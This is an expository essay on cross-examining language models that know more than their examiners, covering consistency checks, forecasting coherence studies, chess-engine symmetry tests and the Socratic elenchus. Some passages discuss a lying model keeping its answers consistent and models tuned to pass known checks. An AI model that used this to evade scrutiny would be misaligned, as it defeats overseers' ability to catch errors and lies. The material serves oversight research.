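# Cross-examining an AI model that knows more than its examiner

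## How cross-examination of a model works, and what changes when the model knows more

Cross-examination tests a claim made by a language model. Someone asks the model further questions about the claim and compares the answers with each other and with the claim. If two of these statements cannot both be true, at least one is false. The idea comes from the courtroom, where a lawyer who never saw the crime can still show that a witness's story is inconsistent. The method is appealing for AI because the questioner, like the lawyer, can start without knowing the answer.

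The examiner is the person or model that asks the questions and looks for contradictions. The examinee is the model whose claim is being tested. The examiner usually gives the verdict too, but sometimes a separate person or model, the judge, does. A set of answers is coherent if they agree with one another, even if they are false. The ground truth is the correct answer, whether or not anyone knows it. A pass is an examination that ends without the examiner finding a contradiction.

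An answer can pass a coherence check and still be wrong, even in simple arithmetic. Fortune (2026) reports an example from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who needs no calculator to reject the claim that 131 times 137 is four million, because two odd numbers cannot have an even product. This check catches the error without working out the right answer, 17,947, but it would not catch 17,949 or any other wrong answer that is odd.

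The capability gap is how far the examinee exceeds the examiner in knowledge or reasoning on a given subject. It varies by subject because a model's abilities are uneven. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models problems that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The best five models solved 96% to 98% of the problems on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across four closely related problems. So the same model can be far ahead of its examiner in number theory and behind it in counting objects in a picture.

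### Missing facts and missing steps

An examiner may lack facts, as when the examinee has read an article that the examiner has not, or it may have all the facts but be unable to follow the steps from them to the conclusion. Quanta Magazine describes a case close to the second. Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to write a nearly 100-page paper on whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. Specialists understood what the paper set out to prove, but they still expected to need time to check the proof, partly because it was so poorly written.

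Researchers use different methods to create a gap in knowledge and a gap in ability. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, created a knowledge gap by giving an article to the stronger model but not to the judge. In their other tasks, both saw the same material, and the gap was in skill and reasoning. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, make the same distinction between a judge with less information and a judge that is a weaker model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, withheld nothing from the judges. They had a strong model argue before laypeople and weaker models, and measured the gap by the strong model's lead on standard benchmarks, though they acknowledge the limits of this measure.

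The two gaps weaken cross-examination in different ways. An examiner that only lacks facts can still see that two dates for the same event conflict, but it cannot see that a supporting answer is false, and it may not know enough to think of the question that would expose a problem. An examiner that cannot follow the reasoning is worse off, because two answers may contradict each other only by way of an argument that it cannot make. It will then pass the model even though the contradiction is in the transcript.

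It also matters whether an examinee that gives a wrong answer is mistaken or lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI models, defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the listener to accept as true. Honesty then depends on whether what a model says matches what it believes, and accuracy on whether what it believes matches the ground truth. A mistaken examinee answers every question as well as it can, so its answers will reveal a false belief if that belief contradicts something true that it also believes. A lying examinee can choose answers that fit its story, and it contradicts itself only when it loses track of that story. More capability should help a liar stay consistent. It should also leave an honest model with fewer mistakes, though the remaining ones may be harder for the examiner to find. The examiner sees only the answers, and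 often cannot tell from them whether the examinee is mistaken or lying.

### The method as it began

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, May 2023) introduced this form of the method. They took the idea from law and quote the film *Witness for the Prosecution*: "Were you lying then or are you lying now?" Cross-examination in court is aimed at witnesses who lie, but Cohen and colleagues were looking for ordinary factual errors, and treated an inconsistency as a sign that the model was unsure of its claim. The models they used are long out of date, so their numbers are mainly of historical interest.

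An examination has three stages. In the setup, the examiner receives the claim and an instruction to write questions that would test it. (GPT-3 was told to imagine trying to prove the claim wrong, and ChatGPT was told to verify it.) The examinee answers. In the follow-up stage, the examiner reads the answers and says whether it has more questions. This continues until it has none or the exchange reaches five turns. In the verdict stage, the examiner has to call the claim correct or incorrect. In 9% to 15% of examinations it did neither, and Cohen and colleagues counted those as rejections.

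The leading example is a claim that Augustus was the first Roman emperor to have a beard. The examiner began by asking who Augustus was, what a Roman emperor was, whether emperors commonly wore beards and who had ruled before him. The examinee answered, among other things, that beards were not common. The examiner then asked whether any records or paintings showed Augustus with a beard. The examinee replied that none were known, and the examiner rejected the claim. The examiner could do this without knowing anything about Augustus, by noticing that the examinee's own answers left the claim unsupported.

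To measure how often this works, Cohen and colleagues used four collections of questions with known answers. LAMA and PopQA contain queries built from simple facts about a person, place or work, and PopQA leans towards obscure ones. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and Natural Questions contains queries from real users. The researchers drew 1,000 questions from each collection, had the examinee answer from memory in the form of a claim, and compared the examiner's verdict with the recorded answer.

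The two main measures are precision and recall. Precision is the share of rejected claims that are false. Recall is the share of false claims that the examiner rejects, and the miss rate is the share that pass. For example, when ChatGPT examined its own answers to PopQA questions, 45.6% of the answers were correct, so about 544 of every 1,000 claims were false. Recall was 84.0%, so the examiner rejected about 457 of those and let 87 pass. Precision was 87.0%, so it also rejected about 68 true claims.

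Those figures come from a version that examined each claim three times and rejected it if it failed at least two examinations. The table gives the range across the four collections, in per cent, alongside the results of a simpler method, asking the model "are you sure?"

| Examiner and examinee in Cohen and colleagues | Recall, "are you sure?" | Recall, one examination | Recall, vote of three | Precision, vote of three |
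|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT examines itself | 18–36 | 71–77 | 76–84 | 82–87 |
| GPT-3 examines itself | 18–23 | 65–70 | 71–78 | 79–83 |
| ChatGPT examines LLaMA-7B | 14–38 | 66–74 | 74–77 | 80–88 |

When ChatGPT expressed doubt about a claim after being asked "are you sure?", the claim was false 78% to 85% of the time, a precision close to that of cross-examination. However, it rarely expressed doubt, so the question missed most of its false claims. Telling ChatGPT in advance to answer "I don't know" when unsure caught more of them, between 52% and 67%, but on LAMA and TriviaQA about half of the answers it withheld would have been correct. Questions about neighbouring facts did better than both methods.

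Cohen and colleagues also tried leaving out the follow-up stage, so that the examiner had to decide after its opening questions. For GPT-3, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) fell from 78.0 to 68.3 on Natural Questions and from 77.2 to 71.1 on TriviaQA. They conclude that follow-up questions are important. They may be, but this comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because the higher scores come from a vote of three examinations. A single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5 on Natural Questions, almost the same as without them. The three examinations differed because the examiner sampled different follow-up questions each time, so removing the follow-ups probably removes the benefit of the vote too.

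Compared with a single examination, follow-ups raised GPT-3's precision by two to five points on all four collections. Recall rose on one collection and fell slightly on the other three. These results suggest that follow-up questions mostly kept true claims from being rejected, while repeating the whole examination caught more false ones.

### Who examined whom

The left column of that table matters most to anyone facing a stronger model, because it shows that the examiner was always at least as strong as the examinee. ChatGPT examined itself, GPT-3 examined itself, and ChatGPT examined LLaMA-7B, a small model that answered 25% to 54% of the questions correctly, compared with 46% to 81% for ChatGPT. Cohen and colleagues also tried LLaMA as an examiner but left out the results because it "did not work well", possibly because it lacked training in following instructions. They did not test a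 working examiner on a more capable model.

In a side experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave a GPT-3 examinee three Wikipedia passages with each question from Natural Questions, which raised its accuracy from 50.1% to 66.4%. A GPT-3 without the passages then examined it. Recall barely changed, from 76.8% to 75.7%, and precision rose. This is mildly encouraging for cases where the examinee knows more than the examiner. But the gap in knowledge was narrow, and the two copies of the model reasoned equally well, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the examiner can't follow the examinee's reasoning.

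The numbers also shouldn't be carried over to a stronger examinee because an examiner that knows as much as the examinee can reject a false claim from its own knowledge, even if the answers contain no contradiction. Cohen and colleagues concede that it would take further analysis to establish whether the examiner really uses the examination to reach its verdict. Some unknown part of the 70% or 80% recall may therefore come from the examiner's own knowledge, and an examiner should expect to lose that part against a stronger examinee.

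Later methods differ in how much they depend on the examiner's own knowledge of the subject. The system in *Cross-Examiner* (2025) takes a model's answer to a multiple-choice question and its explanation, then writes yes-or-no questions and the replies the model would have to give to be consistent with that explanation. A separate step checks whether the actual replies match. This leaves less room for the examiner's opinion about the subject, although the system still has to work out correctly what the explanation implies. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) uses a "blind judge" that relies more on its own knowledge. The judge sees a question and an answer but no reference material, and its instructions tell it to look for both internal inconsistency and conflict with widely known facts, so its verdict combines a test of coherence with a test against the judge's own knowledge.

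### What the transcripts contain

Cohen and colleagues read through 96 of their examinations by hand, half conducted by ChatGPT and half by GPT-3, and half ending in the wrong verdict. In about 60%, the examiner rephrased the original question to see whether the answer would change. ChatGPT also broke the claim into parts in about 75% of its examinations, compared with 10% for GPT-3. For example, to check a claim that Edmund was the second-born Pevensie child in C. S. Lewis's first Narnia book, the examiner asked for the children's birth order, then their ages, then who comes second in the list. Cohen and colleagues suspect that this habit is a large part of why ChatGPT was the better examiner.

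The examinee had given at least one false supporting answer in about 80% of the cases where the examiner wrongly accepted a false claim, compared with about half of the cases where the examiner caught the false claim. Cohen and colleagues read this as a sign that the examinee may hold a large set of false beliefs that fit together, which would leave the examiner with no contradiction to find. Later researchers have studied such self-consistent errors directly. The sample is small, since only 48 of the transcripts ended in a wrong verdict, and in some of those the examiner had rejected a true claim.

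The reading also goes beyond the count, because the supporting answers could be false without agreeing with each other. One of the failures that Cohen and colleagues print in full suggests another explanation. ChatGPT, as examinee, claimed that an octahedron has eight corners, when it has six. Under questioning, it correctly said that the solid has eight faces and 12 edges, but it repeated that there are eight corners and added that three edges meet at each, which is true of a cube. The examiner, also ChatGPT, accepted the claim.

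However, those answers are inconsistent. By Euler's formula, the number of corners of any convex solid, minus its edges, plus its faces, is 2, but these answers give 4. An examiner could have used the formula to reject the claim without knowing how many corners an octahedron has. This examiner had the answers it needed and missed the contradiction, which a gap in reasoning would also produce. Counting false supporting answers does not distinguish this kind of miss from a case in which the false beliefs are consistent with each other.

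False supporting answers can also lead the examiner to reject a true claim. They appeared in about 45% of the cases where the examiner had rejected a correct claim. In one case, GPT-3's original claim was that Cristiano Ronaldo joined Manchester United in 2003, which is correct. When the examiner asked which club he joined that year, GPT-3 answered Sporting CP. Asked for proof, it described official documents and news reports of the move. The examiner then rejected the true claim because of the false answer.

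### The position of an examiner now

In 2023 it was easy to find an examiner as strong as the model being examined, but by late 2026 it often is not. Kelly and colleagues describe the leading models as performing at breakthrough level in mathematics, programming and science, and Carro and colleagues start from the problem that AI systems' tasks are outgrowing people's ability to evaluate them. Recorded answers have also become less reliable as a guide. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) reports that physicists who re-graded leading physics benchmarks by hand found broken evaluations, and models close to the top of the scale.

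An examiner that knows less than the model can still ask questions and compare the answers. But it may not know enough to recognise that the answer about Sporting CP is false, or reason well enough to see that the octahedron's numbers are inconsistent. What can it conclude about a claim when it finds a contradiction, and what can it conclude when it finds none?

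## Choosing questions whose answers can be checked against each other

The examiner in the octahedron case had three numbers that could not all be right, but it missed this because it had no rule to test them by. An examiner can instead start with a rule that the true answers must obey, ask questions that the rule connects, and check the replies against the rule. A set of questions built this way is a consistency check.

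*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gave the idea a general form, for models that outperform people and whose individual decisions no person can grade. One of its examples is a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. A team must survive the group stage to win, so the forecaster must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of doing that too. If it answers 40%, the examiner knows before the tournament starts that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

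Write f(x) for the model's answer to a question x. The examiner needs a relation P among the questions and a relation Q among the answers, both simple enough for a person to verify. Whenever P holds for a set of questions, Q must hold for their true answers. The model is consistent with respect to this pair if, for every set of questions,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

In the World Cup example, P is "the first event cannot happen without the second", and Q is "the second probability is at least as large as the first". Suppose the examiner verifies P and finds that the model's answers violate Q. True answers would satisfy Q, so at least one of the model's answers is false. The examiner doesn't need to know the true answers to reach this conclusion, so the method works however much more the model knows. However, it doesn't show which answer is false.

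One violation of the rule proves an error. Proving that a model never breaks the rule would require testing every set of questions the rule applies to, so a model that passes on a sample may still fail on other questions.

The proof also depends on the examiner being right about P and about the rule. An examiner who writes the opposite of "Will over half of the US Senate be women in 2035?" as "less than half", rather than "less than or equal to half", has left out a 50–50 split and may accuse a consistent model of inconsistency. The rule can also fail. Fluri and colleagues warn that their framework does not fit forecasts that influence the outcome, as when someone avoids a course of action because the model predicted it would go badly.

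### What the examiner has to know

Fluri and colleagues used the first five types of check in this table. The last two are standard in physics and engineering and suit an examiner testing a technical claim.

| Type of check | What must hold among the true answers | What the examiner must know |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The answers are the same | That two wordings mean the same thing |
| Negation | The two probabilities add up to 1 | The exact opposite of the question |
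| Monotonicity | The answers never fall, or never rise, along a series | Which way the quantity can move |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | How to multiply probabilities |
| Symmetry | The value is the same before and after a change | Which changes leave the problem the same |
| Units | Both sides of a formula have the same units | The units of each quantity |
| Limiting case | A general formula reduces to the special one | That one case is a special case of another |

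Paraphrase and negation require little more than a good command of the language, at least outside technical subjects. Monotonicity requires a fact about the world, but often an easy one, such as that the number of people who have climbed Mount Everest cannot go down, or that the record time for the 100 metres cannot go up. Bayes' rule gives two ways to calculate the probability that A and B both happen. An examiner who knows nothing about politics can ask how likely a party is to win the presidency, how likely it is to win the popular vote, and how likely each is given the other. The examiner can then multiply each outcome's probability by the probability of the other given that outcome, and check that the two products match.

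Checks based on symmetry require the examiner to know more about the subject. Rotating a chessboard by 180 degrees leaves the value of a position unchanged only if there are no pawns, which move in one direction, and no right to castle. Someone who doesn't know the rules of chess could not find this check, and might apply it to positions where it does not hold.

Suppose an examiner with no training in structures wants to use units and limiting cases to check a model's answer. The examiner asks how far a horizontal beam, fixed to a wall at one end, sags when a weight F hangs from its free end. The model answers FL³/8EI, where L is the length of the beam, E is the stiffness of the material and I is a number that depends on the shape of the cross-section. With F in newtons, L in metres, E in newtons per square metre and I in metres to the fourth power, the formula gives a result in metres, as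 it should for a distance. If the model had written L² instead of L³, the result would have had no units, and the examiner could have rejected it.

In a separate session, the examiner asks how far the free end sags when the weight hangs at any distance a from the wall. The model answers Fa²(3L − a)/6EI. For a weight at the free end, a = L, which gives FL³/3EI. This disagrees with the model's first answer, so at least one of the two is wrong. The first is wrong, because the 8 belongs to a load spread evenly along the beam. To find the disagreement, the examiner had to notice that one question was a special case of the other and do some algebra.

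As the capability gap widens, the examiner therefore loses checks based on symmetries and limiting cases first, because they depend on understanding the subject. The examiner can still use checks that rest on language and elementary probability, but experiments are needed to determine whether those catch a strong model.

### Chess programs that no person can grade

Chess was the only subject where Fluri and colleagues could test a system already far better than people. They used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that scores a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). For three of their checks, they took 400,000 positions from master-level games and compared Leela's scores before and after a forced move (the only legal one), a move Leela recommended, or a swap of the two sides' positions. For the fourth, they generated 200,000 positions without pawns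 or castling rights and rotated or reflected the board. In all four checks the score should stay the same, or nearly so for recommended moves. The table gives the percentage of positions where the score changed by more than a given amount.

| Check on Leela | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 20.2 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| Recommended move | 19.5 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
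| Forced move | 6.3 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Sides swapped | 0.4 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |

Large failures were rare, but some were obvious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate for Black was 0%. The move was a blunder that let White force checkmate.

Making Leela stronger reduced its failures, though slowly. The program evaluates a position by searching a tree of possible continuations, and the standard setting searched 400 nodes, or positions in that tree. Searching eight times as many cut failures on the recommended-move check by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on how large a difference counted as a failure.

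Fluri and colleagues also searched for failures deliberately with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the boards with the largest disagreement, swaps pieces between them, makes small random changes and repeats. With Leela at 1,600 nodes, random sampling found differences above 0.75 in 0.01% of positions, and the first guided run found them in 0.09%. The guided run found differences above 0.05 less often than random sampling did (8.9% against 15.0%), so its advantage was in finding serious errors. An examiner who can ask only 20 questions can't run this search, and 20 random positions would almost certainly have revealed no serious errors in Leela.

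Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, give a reason for caution about what these failures mean. They repeated an earlier test of symmetries on Stockfish, another very strong program, and reproduced its violations. Violations became much rarer when they replaced many of the artificial positions with positions from real games and let Stockfish look 20 half-moves ahead instead of 10. For each of 200 realistic positions they sampled, Stockfish's results for the symmetric versions no longer differed beyond a certain search depth. Most of the differences came from the order in which Stockfish considers moves, which changes when the board is reflected. Martin and colleagues describe this as a feature of the search.

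If equivalent positions get different values, at least one value must still be wrong. But many of these errors came from an unfinished search, and more search removed them. An examiner should therefore expect this kind of check to find fewer errors as the examinee gets more time to compute, even on positions the examiner understands no better than before.

### Forecasts and bail decisions

For language models, Fluri and colleagues used questions about the future, whose answers nobody knew. They wrote 380 questions in 1,220 variants and put them to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, taking the median of several replies to each. They measured each violation on a scale from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2. The table gives the percentage of strong violations for both models, which have since been superseded.

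| Check | Sets of questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6 | 10.9 |
| Paraphrase | 104 | 30.8 | 12.5 |
| Monotonicity | 50 | 42.0 | 16.0 |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6 | 58.8 |

The better model was far more consistent on the three simpler checks and barely better on Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues take this as a sign that more complex checks may keep finding errors as models improve. But the rows use different scales. The measure for Bayes' rule is a square root, so a gap of 0.04 between the two products counts as strong, while negation needs a gap of 0.2. The two models can still be compared fairly on Bayes' rule, but both figures are high partly because of how the measure is defined.

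When GPT-3.5 received the same question four times, word for word, about 6% of the sets showed a strong violation, compared with about 30% when the wording changed. So most of the paraphrase failures came from the rewording rather than from random variation in its answers.

The bail experiment tested judgments that have no agreed right answer, using the moral rule that a worse criminal record should never help a suspect. GPT-3.5 decided whether each of 1,560 suspects should get bail. For each suspect, Fluri and colleagues also wrote ten variants that differed only in having a better or worse record. In 78 cases (5%), the decision moved the wrong way. Only ten of these were reversals between yes and no, and the rest involved the reply "undecided". The researchers asked about bail rather than the chance of reoffending because they were less sure that the true chance always rises with the number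 of past crimes.

Newer results show that simple checks have become much less effective in some settings but still work in others. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it covers did very well at following two rules when assigning probabilities to the possible outcomes of an event. The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes must not add up to more than 100%, and an outcome must be at least as likely as any other outcome that implies it. This test was easy if the models saw those outcomes side by side.

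Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and asked separately for the probability of each event and of its opposite. The model, released in late 2025, still failed the negation check badly. The average squared gap between the two probabilities' sum and 1 was 0.047, or a typical gap of about 0.22.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current models on the law of total probability, which is harder for the examinee to satisfy but no harder for the examiner to check. Under this law, a direct estimate must match the one calculated from its parts. Suppose a model is given a news source's track record and estimates a 70% chance that the source is careful. In separate sessions, it estimates that the source's latest report has a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and a 50% chance if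 it is careless. Together, these estimates imply a 78% chance that the report is true (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5). If the model's direct estimate is 60%, its answers conflict. Potash never told the models whether the source was careful, so they had to infer it.

Potash measured the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). When p is near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model. The models passed almost all the simple checks, such as whether probabilities add up to 1, and almost all the problems that stated every number and left only a calculation. The large gaps appeared when a model had to reason through a hidden cause, especially if the evidence was verbal and the claim had several linked parts. Longer reasoning was not associated with smaller gaps. GPT-6.1 Sol used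 about 400 tokens of reasoning per answer, while Grok 4.7 used about 7,200 and had a gap of 0.21.

Yuan and colleagues found large failures of negation and Potash found almost none, probably because the tasks differ. Potash put all the evidence into the question, so both answers were based on the same evidence. In Yuan and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 searched the web separately for each forecast and could find different evidence each time. Elementary checks are therefore more useful when the examinee has to gather and weigh evidence than when it only has to calculate.

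Symmetry checks also still expose inconsistencies in some areas. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to evaluate chess positions and rotated versions of them. Each model's two scores were within 300 centipawns of each other, roughly the value of a bishop or knight, for at most 10.6% of the 500 pairs. Five of the six models answered without extended reasoning, so these results probably understate what current models can do. Many replies called a legal position illegal, and 818 of them wrongly reported extra kings.

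### How far consistency tracks accuracy

A forecaster's consistency helps an examiner judge whether its claims are true only if consistent forecasters also tend to be accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They built ten checks from questions whose outcomes they knew but the models did not, and asked the model each question separately. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always says 50% scores 0.25.

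Their main measure of inconsistency is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, whatever happens. If a model gives probability p to an event and q to its opposite, the profit is

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This measure is zero when p + q = 1. For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 it is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues set as the threshold for a violation. For 0.89 and 0.01, whose sum is also off by 0.1, it is nearly six times as large. That seems right, since a ten-point error matters more when one forecast is close to certainty.

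They then compared forecasters based on eight models from 2024. The table shows the correlation between a forecaster's inconsistency on a check and its Brier score, for questions from prediction markets and questions written from news articles.

| Check in Paleka and colleagues | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability: P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
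| The same with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| "A and B" within the limits set by A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional checks tracked accuracy well, but negation and paraphrase did so only on one set of questions. One reason may be that a poor forecaster can easily pass those two. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model that always answers 50% satisfies negation, paraphrase and the law of total probability. By their definitions, it would pass seven of the ten checks. It would fail the conditional checks, which multiply probabilities, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

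These correlations compare one forecaster with another, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated at 0.55 with the Brier score on the market questions and at 0.38 on the news questions, not far below the figures for all ten checks together. The table can help someone choose between forecasters, but it is little help in judging whether a particular answer is true.

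Potash's results are closer to what an examiner needs, because they compare answers from the same model. In all seven models, larger gaps between a model's answers and its decompositions went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this is unavoidable, since two estimates that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. But a small gap does not show that an answer is accurate. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers differed from its decompositions by 0.08 on average and from the truth by 0.34.

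### Tuning a model to the test

If a developer knows which check an examiner will use, the model can learn to pass it. Even a prompt can help. Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to write out the opposite question first and make sure that its two answers added up to 1. Strong violations of negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of paraphrase rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and violations of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%.

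The rises are small in absolute terms, about five sets of questions in each case, and both rates fell under the new instruction when Fluri and colleagues ran the models with more randomness in their replies. So the experiment shows that a large improvement on negation can come without a dependable improvement anywhere else, but not that fixing one check damages the others. The instruction contained no information about the events, so there was little reason for the forecasts to improve.

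Paleka and colleagues found a similar result with a different method. They took GPT-4o mini's forecasts on a question and on logically related questions, then adjusted them to remove the guaranteed profit. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they were not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

Yuan and colleagues provide a newer and sharper comparison. One of their methods changes a set of forecasts by the smallest amount that makes them consistent. If a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five, both become 45%. This method removed every violation and improved GPT-5.1's Brier score by 2.8%. Having a language model reconcile the forecasts without special training also removed every violation, but made the Brier score 4% worse. Averaging ten runs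 of the forecaster left about half of the inconsistency in place but improved the score by 6.6%, so an examiner who ranked the three methods by consistency would put the most accurate one last.

Consistency and accuracy can improve together. Yuan and colleagues trained a model to reconcile related forecasts, which cut consistency violations by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. But the model's training included the outcomes of past events, and it could read the reasoning behind each forecast. Without that reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. The gain seems to have come largely from combining the evidence behind the different answers. An examiner who sees only the final numbers can't tell whether a model has done this or has just changed the numbers to make them agree.

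### A procedure for picking questions

The examiner should write down the rule first, along with how large a discrepancy will count, and try it on a few cases with known answers. This matters most when another model writes the questions. In *Cross-Examiner*'s tests, the best method produced a question that could reveal a contradiction, along with the right expected reply, in only 45% of attempts. Vetting can fix much of this. Yuan and colleagues had a model filter their generated questions, then read 50 approved groups of each type themselves and found no mistakes. This puts the error rate for each type below about 6% with 95% confidence.

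The questions should also make the examinee reach its answers by a different route from the one that led to the claim. If the examiner only paraphrases the original question, whatever false belief or faulty step produced the claim will probably produce it again. In the beam example, a paraphrase might have brought back the same wrong 8, while the question about a weight at any distance exposed the error. Cohen and colleagues' examiners mostly rephrased the question or broke the claim into parts, and breaking it into parts changes the route more.

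Distance between questions is useful only if the examiner can check how the answers should relate without relying on the examinee. The best relations are hard for the examinee to satisfy by accident and easy for the examiner to verify, such as the law of total probability applied to a set of conditional probabilities. An examiner who knows some of the subject should also use limiting cases or symmetries.

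Each question should go to the model in a separate session, with no memory of the others. A model that can see its earlier answers can make the next one fit them, whether or not they are true. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, test models both ways and treat agreement within a single chat as the weaker test. Paleka and colleagues also kept their questions apart, as did Potash, and questioning saved copies of a debater relies on the same principle. With separate sessions, each question has to include its own context, and the examiner must take care that this context does not reveal the earlier answer. Separate sessions will not stop a dishonest model from telling a story that it can reconstruct each time.

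The examiner should also ask each question more than once, in slightly different words. Potash asked each question three times to distinguish unstable answers from a lasting conflict. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26. GLM's answers mostly scattered around agreement, so averaging several replies would remove much of the gap. Gemini's answers varied about as much with the wording, but around a lasting disagreement that averaging would not remove.

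The examiner should use several types of check, keep the choice of checks secret from the model's developer, and aim them at the points on which the claim depends most. Fluri and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether a court will find a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its prediction, but rewording the fact to which the model gave most weight flipped half of its "no violation" predictions. The examiner should also count refusals and unusable replies. In Hu and colleagues' test, the average gap for DeepSeek Chat on rotated boards was calculated from only 32 of the 500 pairs, because the model refused or gave an extreme score on at least one board in each of the others.

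## What a contradiction shows

Euler's formula shows that the examinee's numbers for the octahedron (eight faces, 12 edges and eight corners) conflict, but not which of them is wrong. Changing any one of the three can satisfy the formula. Changing the corners to six gives an octahedron, changing the faces to six gives a cube, and changing the edges to 14 gives a pyramid with a seven-sided base.

An examiner that tried to keep as many answers as possible would reject a true one here. The examinee had also said that three edges meet at each corner. Eight corners with three edges each make 24 edge ends, and so 12 edges, which agrees with the examinee's count. The answers about corners, edges and edges per corner all fit a cube, so the examiner would reject only "eight faces", which is true. It should instead reject two answers, the eight corners and the three edges at each.

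To find the error, the examiner has to be surer of some answers than of others. If it knows that "octahedron" comes from the Greek for "eight faces", it can keep the answer of eight faces. If it also knows that the faces are triangles, it can work out the number of edges. Eight triangles have 24 sides, and two sides meet at every edge, so there are 12 edges. Euler's formula then gives six corners.

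Probabilities show how much this matters. Suppose that, before noticing the contradiction, the examiner gives the claim a probability c of being true, and gives the supporting answers a probability s of all being true. Suppose also that an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. The contradiction rules out the case in which everything is true, which had probability cs. The claim's new probability is

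c(1 − s) / (1 − cs)

Suppose an examiner thinks a claim is 80% likely, then finds that it contradicts the examinee's other answers. If the examiner was 98% sure of those answers, the claim's probability falls to about 7%. If the examiner was only 50% sure of them, it falls to 67%. A contradiction counts heavily against a claim only when the examiner has good reason to trust the other answers, and an examiner that knows less than the examinee often has no such reason.

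### Questions for an examiner without knowledge

Aristotle argues in *On Sophistical Refutations* that someone who doesn't know a subject can still examine a person who claims to know it. The examiner asks about certain consequences of the subject's theory. A person can know these without knowing the theory, but anyone who knows the theory must know them.

An examiner who has never studied physics can show that an explanation of the tides is wrong. Suppose someone who claims to understand the tides says that the Moon pulls the sea into a single bulge on the side of the Earth facing it. The Earth turns under that bulge once a day, so a harbour should have one high tide a day. Most coasts have two, as people who live there know.

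Someone who accepts an explanation that gives most harbours one high tide a day shows the examiner that they don't understand the tides. Giving the right number proves very little, since a fisherman could do that without knowing what causes the tides. Aristotle thought that everybody, including amateurs, examines people in this way, using common principles that they know "just as well as the scientist".

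He also held that every subject has some of these common points, but subjects vary greatly in how many they have and how close those points come to the claim in question. An examiner testing a claim about a bridge can ask which way a beam bends and whether a thicker one bends less. If the claim is that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, it is hard to think of any consequence that a layperson would know. As the capability gap widens, fewer of the examinee's claims have a consequence that the examiner would know.

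### A false view or a lack of knowledge

Scholars of ancient philosophy have argued for four decades about what a refutation by questioning proves. Their main case is Socrates, who in Plato's early dialogues gets someone to state a view, then gets them to agree to further statements that together contradict it. Wolfsdorf (2012), in *Socratic Philosophizing*, gives the example of Charmides, a young man who says that sound-mindedness is restraint. Charmides then agrees that sound-mindedness is always fine and that restraint is not always fine, so he and Socrates conclude that the definition is false. But Charmides could have kept his definition by taking back either of the other two statements.

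In 1983 Gregory Vlastos named this "the problem of the elenchus", from the Greek word for refutation, and proposed a solution. He suggested that Socrates assumes anyone with a false moral belief also has true beliefs that contradict it, and that Socrates believes, from long experience of argument, that his own moral beliefs are consistent. If both assumptions hold, all of Socrates' moral beliefs are true, because a false one would contradict something else he believes. The premises he accepts are then true, so the view they contradict is false.

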